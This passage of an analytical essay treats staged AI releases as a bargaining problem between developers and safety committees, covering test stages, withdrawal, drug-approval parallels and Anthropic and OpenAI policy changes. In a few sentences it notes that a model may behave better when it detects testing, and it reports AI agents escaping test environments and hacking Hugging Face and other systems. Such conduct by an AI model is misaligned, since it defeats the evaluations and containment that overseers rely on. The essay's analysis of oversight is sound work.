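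These models fit releases imperfectly. In them, a bigger project is always better for both sides as long as they cooperate, so no committee would be content to stop at 0.4. Betrayal in the models is also obvious immediately. In an actual release, a developer that quietly weakens a safeguard might go undetected for several stages, and the committee would widen the release because of a good record that the developer had not earned.

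### Choosing how long an approval lasts

Before the first approval, the developer and the committee should settle whether and when the developer may ask for a broader release. A final agreement on a narrow release preserves the leapfrogging strategy and gives a cautious committee nearly what it wants. But a final agreement suits a business contract better than a safety review, because it prevents the parties from acting on later evidence that the model is safer than they thought. The agreement must also cover slightly retrained versions of the model, or the developer could return with one a month later and ask for a broader release.

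The parties could instead lock the agreement for a fixed number of periods. To extend the two-type example again, suppose that when the lock ends, the developer asks for the most a cautious committee will then approve. If the lock is too short, a permissive committee will accept the first stage and wait for the lock to end. The table shows, to three decimal places, the broadest first stage that a permissive committee will still refuse when the discount factor is 0.95.

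| Length of lock | Broadest workable first stage | Next proposal if the committee accepts | Developer's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 periods or fewer | None | – | – |
| 9 periods | 0.002 | 0.798 | 0.861 |
| 12 periods | 0.056 | 0.744 | 0.846 |
| 15 periods | 0.128 | 0.672 | 0.836 |
| 20 periods | 0.329 | 0.471 | 0.836 |
| 30 periods | 0.365 | 0.435 | 0.836 |
| Permanent | 0.380 | None | 0.836 |

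If the developer can make a proposal every month, the lock has to last at least nine months, and a nine-month lock allows only a first stage barely broader than no release. A first stage of 0.1 or broader needs a lock of at least 15 months. Proposing 0.8 at the start would have given the developer 0.8 with no lock. A developer in a fast-moving market would rarely accept a lock of nine months or more for at most about an extra 0.06.

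The developer's remaining choice is to keep the stages open and agree in advance on the tests that will decide each expansion. It then stops trying to identify the committee's type from its answers and relies on the stage to produce evidence that changes what the committee wants. If the current stage is at 0.4 and the committee's ideal point is also 0.4, the committee will never approve more without such a change. Each increase of 0.1 in its ideal point raises the most it will approve by 0.2, so it will approve up to 0.6 if good results raise its ideal point to 0.5, and up to 0.8 if they raise it to 0.6.

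Agreeing on the tests beforehand protects the developer from a satisfied committee that keeps asking for one more study. But the committee should be careful about letting a pass trigger the next stage automatically, because it would then be approving the whole sequence at once. Suppose its ideal point stays at 0.4, and it allows 0.4 for one period and 0.8 after that. With a discount factor of 0.95, the committee values this sequence only 0.02 more than no release. It should therefore agree to automatic expansion only if passing results would make it want a broader release.

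## Designing stages that produce evidence

A stage can change what the committee wants only if it produces evidence that the committee can judge for itself. The developer usually knows more about the model's safety because it trained the model and ran the first tests. But it also wants a broad release, so the committee can't rely on its word.

### What a test stage is worth

Suppose a model is either safe or unsafe. To the committee, full release is worth +1 if the model is safe and −4 if it is unsafe, compared with no release. Both sides know these values. The committee thinks there is a 70% chance that the model is safe, so full release is worth

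0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−4) = −0.5,

and it refuses. It would approve only if the chance of safety were at least 80%, the point at which the expected gain and the expected loss are equal.

The developer then proposes to open the model to 10% of users first. If gains and losses are proportional to the number of users, the committee loses 0.05 on average in this stage, a tenth of 0.5. The stage exposes an unsafe model 80% of the time and never raises a false alarm. The developer withdraws the model after an alarm and otherwise releases it to everyone.

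| Model | Result of the stage | Chance | What follows | Effect on the committee's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | No alarm | 0.70 | Full release | +0.70 |
| Unsafe | Alarm | 0.24 | Withdrawal | 0 |
| Unsafe | No alarm | 0.06 | Full release | −0.24 |
| Either | Cost of the stage itself | – | – | −0.05 |
| Total | | | | +0.41 |

The committee should accept this plan even though it would refuse both a full release and a permanent release to 10% of users. If the stage passes without an alarm, the chance that the model is safe rises to 0.70/0.76, or about 92%, which is above the 80% the committee requires.

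If the stage catches a share d of unsafe models, the plan is worth 1.2d − 0.55 to the committee, so the committee accepts only if d is above about 46%. If d is between 42% and 46%, the committee would approve full release after a stage that raised no alarm, but the plan's value would still be negative. False alarms matter less here. Each 10 percentage points of false alarms lowers the plan's value by 0.07.

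The developer also has to act on an alarm. If detection is 80% and the developer withdraws the model with probability w after an alarm, but otherwise goes on to full release, the plan is worth 0.96w − 0.55, so the committee accepts only if w is at least about 57%. The committee is much safer if it keeps a vote on the next stage, because it could then hold the model at 10% of users even if the developer never withdrew it. At worst, this would lower the plan's value by 0.24 × 0.1 × 4, or about 0.10, from 0.41 with certain withdrawal to 0.31.

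Withdrawal can also do harm. If that harm is k on the committee's scale, the plan is worth 0.41 − 0.24k, so the committee should refuse the stage when k is above about 1.7. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2023), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, conclude more generally that a regulator should allow an activity it expects to be harmful, in order to learn about it, only if the activity is easy enough to undo. They also warn that firms may deliberately make undoing it harder. Their example is Facebook, which made a break-up harder when it began integrating its platform with WhatsApp's. A developer could do something similar by encouraging customers to build a preview into systems they can't easily replace.

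The committee can be more lenient about initial approval if a release is easy to withdraw. Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2022), in *Regulation with experimentation*, model tests before approval, followed by further learning and possible withdrawal. They conclude that a regulator that requires authorisation should be lenient in granting it. This would be poor advice for a release of model weights, because the developer cannot withdraw them.

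### When the developer controls the evidence

A developer that can choose the test has little reason to offer one that catches 80% of unsafe models. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) studies a party that pays for research, makes the results public and asks another party for approval. It compares three arrangements that differ in what each party can commit to.

In the first case, the developer can make only one request. It tests until the committee thinks the model is 80% likely to be safe, then asks for approval. The committee approves but gains nothing on average. If testing is free and neither side minds waiting, a developer whose model starts with a 70% chance of being safe wins approval 87.5% of the time (0.7/0.8). One in five approved models is unsafe. Testing stops only about 42% of unsafe models, the smallest share that would persuade the committee.

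In the second arrangement, the committee can keep sending the developer back for more evidence. Because the committee doesn't pay for the research, it requires more than 80%. But the developer then needs stronger evidence to win approval, so it gives up sooner when early results are bad.

In the third arrangement, the committee commits to a standard before the research begins. Its best standard is still above 80% but lower than the one it would insist on otherwise, because a more lenient standard keeps the developer testing longer. Both sides do better than in the second arrangement, which is another reason to agree on tests in advance. Henry and Ottaviani see a similar progression in American drug regulation. A 1938 law let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ask companies for more evidence, and amendments in 1962 let it set standards before trials began.

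They also find that the first arrangement can give the two parties the highest combined payoff when research or delay is expensive enough. That total leaves out effects on everyone else, so it is a poor guide to AI releases unless the committee's payoff includes harm to the public.

In McClellan's (2022) *Experimentation and Approval Mechanisms*, the regulator has more power. It can commit to any rule, including one that changes with the results, but the company running the tests can quit. The best rule starts with a fixed standard. When the results are so bad that the company would otherwise quit, the regulator lowers the standard just enough to keep it testing, and never raises it again. As a result, products approved after a long time are more likely to be bad.

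A safety committee has less reason than the regulator to make concessions. The regulator makes them because testing costs the company money, so the company might otherwise stop. A developer often earns money from a preview and is unlikely to abandon it. If the developer asks for an easier standard after a bad result, the committee should first ask whether the developer would otherwise stop testing.

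McClellan also considers a company that starts out knowing more than the regulator. The regulator can offer a fast track, with a lower standard, to companies that say they are confident in their product. If a company's results then fall below a set level, it loses the fast track and faces a higher standard. This is more likely to happen to a company that exaggerated its confidence than to an honest one, so the fast track discourages exaggeration.

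Without a penalty of this kind, a developer's willingness to be tested is weak evidence that its model is safe. Suppose the developer gains 0.1 from the 10% stage and 1 from full release, whether or not the model is safe. A developer that secretly knows its model is unsafe still has a 20% chance of passing, so it can expect to gain 0.1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.3 from the stage, before subtracting any loss from failing. Since it fails 80% of the time, it will turn the stage down only if the loss from failing is more than 0.3/0.8, or 0.375.

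The developer may also control when evidence arrives. In Orlov, Skrzypacz and Zryumov's *Persuading the Principal to Wait* (2020), one party designs each test and another makes the decision, and neither can commit to its future choices. The outcome depends on whether the designer wants the decision sooner or later.

A product manager who wants an early launch ends up disclosing everything immediately, because the executive making the decision knows that more evidence is coming and would otherwise wait for it. But a drug company that wants to delay a recall may release evidence gradually, with just enough reassurance to keep the regulator from acting. The regulator gains nothing from this evidence if the two sides disagree strongly. If they largely agree, the company can credibly promise a fully informative test later, and the regulator benefits from waiting.

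Before approval, a developer wants the committee to act quickly, but once a stage is running, it wants to delay withdrawal. The committee should therefore settle what the developer will measure, and when it will report, before the stage begins. Orlov and colleagues suggest that companies may want to hand trials to a third party so that they can commit to future tests. In their model, these trials are more informative but come later. But *Persuasion and Optimal Stopping* (2024) describes a setting in which a party that prefers delay does just as well without being able to commit to future evidence.

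The committee may not know what the developer could learn. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) looks for the rule that best protects a regulator in the worst case. The resulting rule charges a fixed fee for taking part and lets the developer choose how far to continue, up to a hard limit. The limit guards against what the paper calls weak optimism. Each month without a disaster makes the developer slightly more confident, and that may be enough for it to continue when a regulator with the same information would want to stop.

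The regulator can move the limit only when its own beliefs change. In a staged release, the committee could let the developer make its own decisions within a stage but refuse to extend the stage if the only change is that the developer has become more confident.

### Giving defenders a head start

A stage can also make full release less harmful without revealing anything about the model. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) analyses this possibility for AI models that find security flaws. Software makers can use such a model to fix flaws and attackers can use it to exploit them, but fixing a flaw takes more steps than exploiting it.

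The game has three players: an AI lab, a defender and an attacker. The lab moves first. It can give the defender the new model for a period it chooses while the attacker has only the previous one, release the model to both at once, or withhold it from both. The defender and attacker then each take one action per round. The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. The attacker has to find the flaw and build an exploit, or work out an exploit from the defender's patch.

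An attack on a completely unpatched flaw does 1 unit of damage per round, and the damage falls as the patch spreads. The defender's welfare is the negative of the sum of the damage it suffers and the cost of its own actions. The lab's payoff is the defender's welfare minus a fixed cost for each round the lab withholds the model from the attacker.

Landolt and colleagues set the contest at 48 rounds of one week each. Flaws take about 63 days to fix on average, according to industry data, so they assumed that a patch reaches all users nine rounds after release. Because they had no direct measurements of how often each action succeeds, they gave benchmark results and other evidence to five simulated security experts, all running on GPT-5.1, and averaged their estimates. The table shows the averages for two successive Anthropic models.

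| Action | Chance of success per round with Claude Opus 4.6 | With Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Find a flaw | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Build an exploit | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Turn a patch into an exploit | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Write a patch | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Test a patch | 0.29 | 0.37 |

At these success rates, a head start with Mythos Preview lets the defender finish first on average. An action that succeeds 31% of the time takes an average of 1/0.31, or about 3.2, rounds. If both sides have Mythos Preview, the attacker needs 1/0.31 + 1/0.26 = 7.1 rounds to find a flaw and build an exploit, while the defender needs 1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 + 1 = 10.2 rounds to ship a patch, including one for shipping. If the defender has Mythos Preview but the attacker has only Opus 4.6, the attacker needs 1/0.22 + 1/0.14 = 11.7 rounds, which is more than the defender's 10.2.

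Giving both sides a better model barely helped the defender. When both moved from GPT-4o, the weakest of the five models studied, to Mythos Preview, attack frequency rose from 0.27 to 0.34 and the defender's welfare rose only from −13.79 to −13.22. Keeping the attacker one model behind raised the defender's welfare to −9.47.

For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, with two flaws to fix, the lab's best choice was 24 rounds of early access, or about 168 days. This raised the defender's welfare by 3.48 compared with immediate public release and cut the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27. At the assumed penalty of 0.05 per round, the delay reduced the lab's payoff by 1.2, leaving it a net gain of 2.28.

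The case for some early access is stronger than the case for 168 days of it. Landolt and colleagues randomly varied the estimated success rates 150 times for each of four steps between models, and early access was best in 80% to 95% of the trials. But the best length of early access fell to 12 rounds when there was only one flaw, and it shrinks as the cost of delay rises. They chose that cost themselves because there are no public data on it, and they caution that their result identifies a strategy, not a precise duration.

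The game also leaves out much of what makes approval difficult. It has no veto-holder, nobody learns whether the model is safe, and the attacker never gets the early version. The lab counts the defender's losses as its own. It can also commit to the length of early access before the contest starts, but a real developer facing competition may be unable to make that commitment. Landolt and colleagues acknowledge that a lab weighing its own interests may choose a shorter period than is best for society, and they leave competition between labs for future work.

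A veto-holder can still use the idea alongside a test. In the earlier example, suppose that patching during the 10% stage reduces the harm of fully releasing an unsafe model from 4 to 3. The plan's value then rises from 0.41 to 0.47. If the stage detected nothing, the committee would accept the plan only if patching cut the harm below about 2.2.

### Who gets access, and how many

Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected partners early access to Mythos Preview. Landolt and colleagues treat the programme as a head start for defenders. They report that Mozilla used the model to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser before public release, roughly ten times as many as with Opus 4.6. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, describe the programme as a way to learn about the model's risks before a wider release.

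Fixing flaws and learning about misuse require different users. Software companies are good at fixing flaws but rarely want to misuse the model, so their good behaviour is weak evidence of how the public will behave. A committee that wants to learn about misuse needs a more varied group, or testers whose job is to attack the safeguards. It should also help choose the participants, since a developer could fill the stage with its most careful customers. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) goes further by proposing that regulators run the access tiers, which it defines by purpose (learning, exploration and frontier work).

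The developer will usually want a larger stage than the committee does. In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, a larger test is more likely to produce useful information but exposes more people to harm. The developer bears only part of that harm and may also be too optimistic about it. Taxing the harm doesn't solve the problem if the regulator can't observe what the developer believes. Instead, Guerreiro and colleagues recommend that the regulator require a limited test when the risk is high enough, then use the results to decide whether to allow full release.

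A small disagreement about harm can have a large effect on the size of the test. Suppose the chance that a stage produces a useful result is the square root of the share of users in it, so a stage with 25% of users succeeds half the time. A useful result catches 80% of unsafe models, as before. Without one, the committee refuses full release. The committee's payoff from a stage with a share x of users is

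0.46√x − 0.5x,

which is highest when x is about 21%. If the developer has the same payoffs except that it puts the harm from an unsafe model at 3.5 instead of 4, its payoff is 0.49√x − 0.35x, and it wants a stage with 49% of users.

The parties can let the evidence so far determine each stage's size, rather than fixing every size at the start. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) proposes an algorithm that does this for ordinary technology products. It expands the share of users who get the release as fast as it can while keeping a low probability of using up a risk budget agreed beforehand. A committee might find it easier to agree on such a budget than on a long list of percentages. The method depends on harms showing up promptly in the data, so it suits faulty features better than rare disasters.

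### What to measure and when to stop

A useful measure gives different results for safe and unsafe models. The number of satisfied customers is a poor measure, because people may like an unsafe model as much as a safe one. Confirmed cases of serious misuse are better, but some will occur even with a safe model, so the parties have to decide how many are too many.

Suppose that a 10% stage averages 0.5 serious incidents if the model is safe and 2 if it is unsafe, and that incidents occur independently. The table shows the results of different thresholds, using the same payoffs as before.

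| Withdraw the model after | Safe models withdrawn | Unsafe models withdrawn | Chance of full release | Plan's value to the committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 incident | 39% | 86% | 47% | 0.21 |
| 2 incidents | 9% | 59% | 76% | 0.10 |
| 3 incidents | 1% | 32% | 89% | −0.17 |

The committee prefers the strictest threshold, withdrawal after a single incident, even though many safe models would be withdrawn. After one incident, the chance that the model is safe is about 72%, which is too low for the committee to approve it. The developer would much rather wait for a second incident, so it will have a strong incentive to argue that the first doesn't count. The parties should agree on the threshold, and on what counts as an incident, before anyone sees the results.

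A longer stage produces more evidence but delays the benefits of a safe model. Suppose three months of testing catch 80% of unsafe models and six months catch 90%, while the harm from exposure doubles. If each month's delay reduces the value of full release by 5%, the plan is worth about 0.34 to the committee with three months of testing and 0.33 with six, so the committee has little reason to prefer either. The developer prefers three months, because with six its expected value from full release falls from 0.65 to 0.54, if it values a safe and an unsafe release equally.

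If a stage is meant to give defenders time, a fixed date may be the wrong way to end it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) recommends tying early access to milestones, such as tested patches, protected systems and coverage of the open-source software that others rely on. It also recommends that a release decision include the conditions for reopening it. With milestones alone, a slow software maker could hold up the developer's release, so the parties could also set a latest date, after which the committee has to decide on the evidence it has.

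### What a limited group cannot reveal

A small stage is unlikely to reveal rare harms. Suppose an unsafe model causes a serious incident for one user in 100,000 during the stage and a safe model causes none. If the model is unsafe, a stage with 10,000 users has about a 10% chance of revealing an incident. The stage would need about 61,000 users to reach the 46% detection rate that made the earlier plan acceptable, and about 161,000 to reach 80%. These figures assume that the users are typical of the public and that someone notices every incident.

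The strength of the evidence from a stage without incidents therefore depends on how many users it included. If 10,000 users have no incidents, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 3,300, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, 100 million users would have about 30,000 incidents.

Adding users doesn't help detect harms that take time to appear. In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, a technology's early effects can differ from its long-run effects, so some uncertainty remains even after a successful test. Other harms depend on how many people use the model at once. AI-written political messages could distort an election if there were enough of them, but a preview with 10,000 users would not produce that many. Determined attackers may also wait for the public release, and a model that detects it is being tested may behave better during the test than after it.

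The committee should list these harms before the stage begins and ask for separate evidence on each. For rare misuse, a few skilled testers trying to cause harm may reveal more than thousands of ordinary customers. For harms that appear only at scale, the next stage may be the first real test, so the committee has reason to keep it small enough to withdraw, even if the previous stage went perfectly.

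## Making withdrawal and other promises hold

A test stage protects the committee only if someone ends it when the results are bad. In the earlier example, with a stage open to 10% of users, the committee accepted the plan only if it expected the developer to withdraw the model at least 57% of the time after an alarm. The developer has good reason to promise this before the stage begins, but after an alarm it has paying customers and a strong motive to believe that the alarm was false.

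Suppose that ignoring the alarm is worth G to the developer. There is a chance q that someone notices the broken promise and imposes a cost L. The developer keeps its word if

qL ≥ G.

If outsiders would notice a breach only half the time, the penalty has to be at least twice what full release is worth to the developer. If they would notice 95% of the time, a penalty of about 1.05 times that value is enough. Few penalties are that large, so it often works better if the developer doesn't control the decision.

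| Device | What it binds | Who enforces it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Specific acts, such as withdrawal after an alarm | A court or arbitrator | The parties waive it, or damages cost less than compliance |
| Published policy | The company's stated conduct | Mostly the company itself | The company rewrites it |
| Technical limit on access | What users can do | Whoever controls the servers | Users get around it, or the controller loosens it |
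| Expiring approval | How long a release lasts | The veto-holder, by not renewing | Renewal becomes a formality |
| Reserved power to restrict | Nothing until someone uses it | The veto-holder | Using it becomes too disruptive |
| Statute | Every company it covers | A regulator and the courts | Narrow scope, slow enforcement or repeal |

Contracts work better for promises between businesses than for promises about public safety. A partner can sue for its own lost sales, but if a developer ignores an alarm, most of the harm falls on people who never signed the contract, so the partner may have little loss to claim. American courts also generally won't enforce a fixed penalty far above the expected loss. A contract can get around this by giving the other side some control, for example by letting a cloud company that runs the model stop serving it after an alarm.

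The parties to a contract can also agree to drop a term that has become inconvenient for both. OpenAI's commitments to the attorneys general of Delaware and California are harder to undo, because the company and its safety committee can't waive them on their own. By contrast, OpenAI's protocols for its embedded evaluators cover disputes, conflicts of interest and publication, so they govern the evaluators' work and leave the release decision with the company.

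### Hosted access and released weights

A developer that hosts its model can withdraw it completely, lock particular abilities or close it to new customers, but these technical limits are imperfect. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick Astra into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, the model refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has other filters and monitors for requests that the model fails to refuse.

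Maintaining the limits also takes computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the work it covers. A developer short of computing power will be tempted to cut back on monitoring. When monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This rule guards against hesitation by making pausing the default, but OpenAI can still change it.

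A technical limit binds the developer only if the developer needs someone else's agreement to loosen it. For instance, the cloud company could hold a second key so that neither side could widen access alone.

None of this works for published weights, because the developer can't recall them. If the first 10% of users in the earlier example received the weights, any of them could pass on a copy. The stage would then be worth about −0.5 to the committee, the same as full release, and a promise to withdraw would add nothing. A committee should therefore ask for all the evidence it needs from hosted stages before it considers releasing the weights.

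### Approvals that expire and powers held in reserve

An approval with an end date lapses unless the veto-holder renews it, so the developer has to return with evidence. This keeps the developer from benefiting from the veto-holder's inattention, as it could if the approval lasted until someone acted to end it.

But an expiry date also changes the fallback for the next negotiation. A committee with an ideal point of 0.4 that has permanently approved a release of 0.3 will accept at most 0.5 next. If the approval expires and no release remains, the limit goes back up to 0.8, or to 0.9 if the disruption to users would make that outcome 0.1 worse for the committee. A developer that knows the committee's preferences can exploit this by asking for much more on the renewal date.

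The committee can reduce the problem by having an expired approval return the model to its previous stage. With a fallback of 0.2, the committee would accept at most 0.6. It could also limit the renewal hearing to the existing terms and make the developer apply separately for a broader release.

If the veto-holder keeps the power to reimpose restrictions, the approval doesn't need regular renewal, but the veto-holder has to be willing to use that power. In the earlier example, an unsafe model open to 10% of users causes a loss of 0.4 for the committee. If withdrawing the model would cause 0.5 of disruption, the committee will leave it running even when certain that it is unsafe, and the developer can foresee this. Smaller restrictions, such as locking one dangerous ability, cause less disruption, so they are more believable threats.

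### How Anthropic changed its policy

Published policies are the easiest commitments to make, and companies have revised them often enough to show how binding they are. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The executive summary of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described it as a public promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophe without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

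The first changes to the policy were small. Anthropic (2026) logs them publicly, along with its own lapses. In October 2024 it reported completing one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed testing. In May 2025 it narrowed a security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, and eight days later it applied that standard to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic considered the 2024 lapses minor and disclosed them voluntarily, but both changes made the policy easier to meet.

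The third version, a complete rewrite from February 2026, dropped the unconditional promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version in effect since July, attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer stopped to build safeguards while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

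The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the more demanding recommendations alone. Instead, it has made commitments that depend on what competitors do, with the aim of following the recommendations when it is confident that other relevant developers are following them too.

Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments". *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that in October, nearly three months early, the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons safeguards. This is evidence that a public goal can motivate a company, although Anthropic chooses the goals, judges whether it has met them and can change them.

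Some of the revisions strengthened oversight. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's board, has been able to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports. It also has the power to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers.

*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, welcomes the policy's added transparency but points out that the policy still relies largely on what Anthropic reports about itself. GovAI worries that other companies will use the rewritten policy as an excuse to weaken their own promises. On balance, it prefers honesty about a company's constraints to commitments the company won't keep. A veto-holder has reason to agree, because relying on a promise that the developer will abandon under pressure is worse than having no promise.

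One threshold in the new policy concerns AI doubling the pace of AI progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a securities filing of 10 November in which Anthropic said it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The day before, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the company's overall progress. A committee that tied its approval to "the threshold" would need to specify which of the two it meant.

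Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that on 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. The company had clarified in April that it could pause whenever it saw fit, even if its policy didn't require it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes Anthropic's recent measures as voluntary first steps that it hopes to formalise, though he still considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable. The pause shows that Anthropic is willing to make a sacrifice for safety, but because the pause is voluntary, the company can end it when it chooses.

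### How OpenAI applied and revised its framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains a stronger promise. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do, the company's leaders decide, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees them. OpenAI also said it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

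The time to keep the promise came in 2026, when OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, that it couldn't rule out that Astra was at the Critical level. By 18 August, it had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. It attributed the slowdown to Astra and to AI agents having broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused development for safety reasons.

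OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and confirmed on 1 September that Astra was at the Critical level. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the model's release on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. Smaller-scale training had continued under stricter controls, so OpenAI never stopped development completely.

OpenAI was also revising the rules while it applied them. In August, it said it needed an approach that went beyond the existing framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, when many of the dangers it covered were still theoretical. OpenAI had good reason to update it, but its own staff and leaders decided what a Critical standard required, whether Astra's safeguards met it and when training could resume. The framework probably delayed the release and improved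 its safeguards, without giving any outside party the power to insist on more.

OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable protections. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

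The last condition prevents two companies with the same clause from taking turns to undercut each other, because only the more protective of the two can relax its safeguards. But it lets the least careful developer determine how far everyone else can relax theirs. If safeguards were scored from 0 to 10 and a rival released a model scoring 3, OpenAI could move from 8 to just above 3, provided it judged that overall risk would barely rise. That judgement is easier to make once a dangerous model is available elsewhere.

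Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause when OpenAI introduced it. The online commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected more broadly that the document "isn't much of a commitment", and that OpenAI had not worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities. The defence, which is the same as Anthropic's, is that a careful company that holds back alone may lose business without making the public any safer.

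Such a clause means that the terms a veto-holder approved could change because of something a third company did. The committee can state in its sign-off that a rival's release is a reason to vote again and doesn't permit the developer to change the safeguards itself. More generally, the committee should treat a published policy as a forecast of how the developer will behave. The policy makes broken promises easier to notice, but the committee should write anything it depends on into the approval.

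### What accelerated drug approval shows

The US Food and Drug Administration's accelerated approval programme is the best-documented system for approving a product first and confirming its value later. Since 1992, the FDA has let companies sell drugs for serious conditions based on early signs, such as a shrinking tumour, that are reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company usually has to run a confirmatory trial afterwards. If the trial fails or the company doesn't pursue it diligently, the FDA can withdraw the approval.

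Many of these trials run late. In *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval Raise Concerns* (2022), the health department's inspector general counted 278 applications with accelerated approval. Companies had not finished the trials for 104 of them, and 35 of those had at least one trial past its original completion date. Between 2018 and 2021, the public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid spent more than $18 billion on drugs with overdue trials. A company already selling its drug has little reason to quickly finish a trial that might end those sales.

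Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, followed 46 uses of cancer drugs that the FDA approved between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, 29 had regular approval, 10 were off the market and 7 were still awaiting a decision. Confirmatory trials had shown that patients lived longer or better in only 20 of the 46 cases, so at least 9 of the 29 received regular approval without such evidence. The typical time to withdrawal did fall over the period, from 9.9 years to 3.6.

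Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, shows how slow withdrawal can be. The FDA approved it in 2011 after a trial in which women who took it were less likely to give birth early. The confirmatory trial had trouble recruiting in the United States, where doctors were already prescribing the drug and women had little reason to risk getting a placebo. About three-quarters of its 1,708 participants were in other countries. In 2019 it found that 11.0% of women taking Makena gave birth before 35 weeks, against 11.5% of those on a placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

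FDA staff proposed withdrawal in October 2020, but the manufacturer asked for a hearing, which was held two years later. The outside advisers voted 14 to 1 for withdrawal, and the FDA ordered it in April 2023. The process took about four years, even though the agency had clear legal authority and evidence from a failed trial.

Congress changed the FDA's accelerated approval programme in December 2022. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants approval, companies have to report progress about every six months, and the agency can withdraw approval through a faster procedure. A safety committee could copy the first change by refusing to open a stage until the monitoring is running and the outside testers are in place, so that the developer can't save money by postponing the evidence.

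The comparison with AI has limits. A drug's chemistry stays the same throughout its trial, while a developer may retrain its model several times in a year. Even the faster withdrawals took 3.6 years, by which time most AI models would be obsolete. Drug trials also measure effects on the people who take the drug, whereas a model can harm people who have never used it, and attackers adapt to its safeguards. A hosted model is easier to withdraw than a drug because the developer can switch it off for everyone without recovering stock from pharmacies. But the delays in withdrawing Makena came mostly from procedure and incentives, which a fast off switch doesn't remove.

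### What the law binds at the end of 2026

Existing law mostly requires companies to disclose and follow their own rules, or applies after a release. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. They can change the framework, but must publish a justification within 30 days of a material change. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, a small sum for a leading developer.

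The European Union has stronger powers. The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026) that on 2 August the European Commission gained the power to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their providers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum fine is €1.2 billion. If the company expects a one-in-four chance of that fine, the expected cost is €300 million, or less than three days' turnover. The threat of losing access to the European market is probably a stronger deterrent.

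When the Commission has serious concerns about a model, the AI Act lets it discuss them with the provider. If the provider offers specific safety measures, the Commission can make that offer legally binding. A developer could then convince others that it will keep a promise it would otherwise be free to revise.

The Commission has yet to test these powers in a major case. Reuters reported on 4 December, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month, after AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the law does not cover such testing because it exempts research.

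The main national arrangement in the United States, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is voluntary. Companies signed it with President Donald Trump on 29 September 2026. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These dates let outsiders see who is late. A company that misses one may lose the government's goodwill, but the accord sets no legal penalty.

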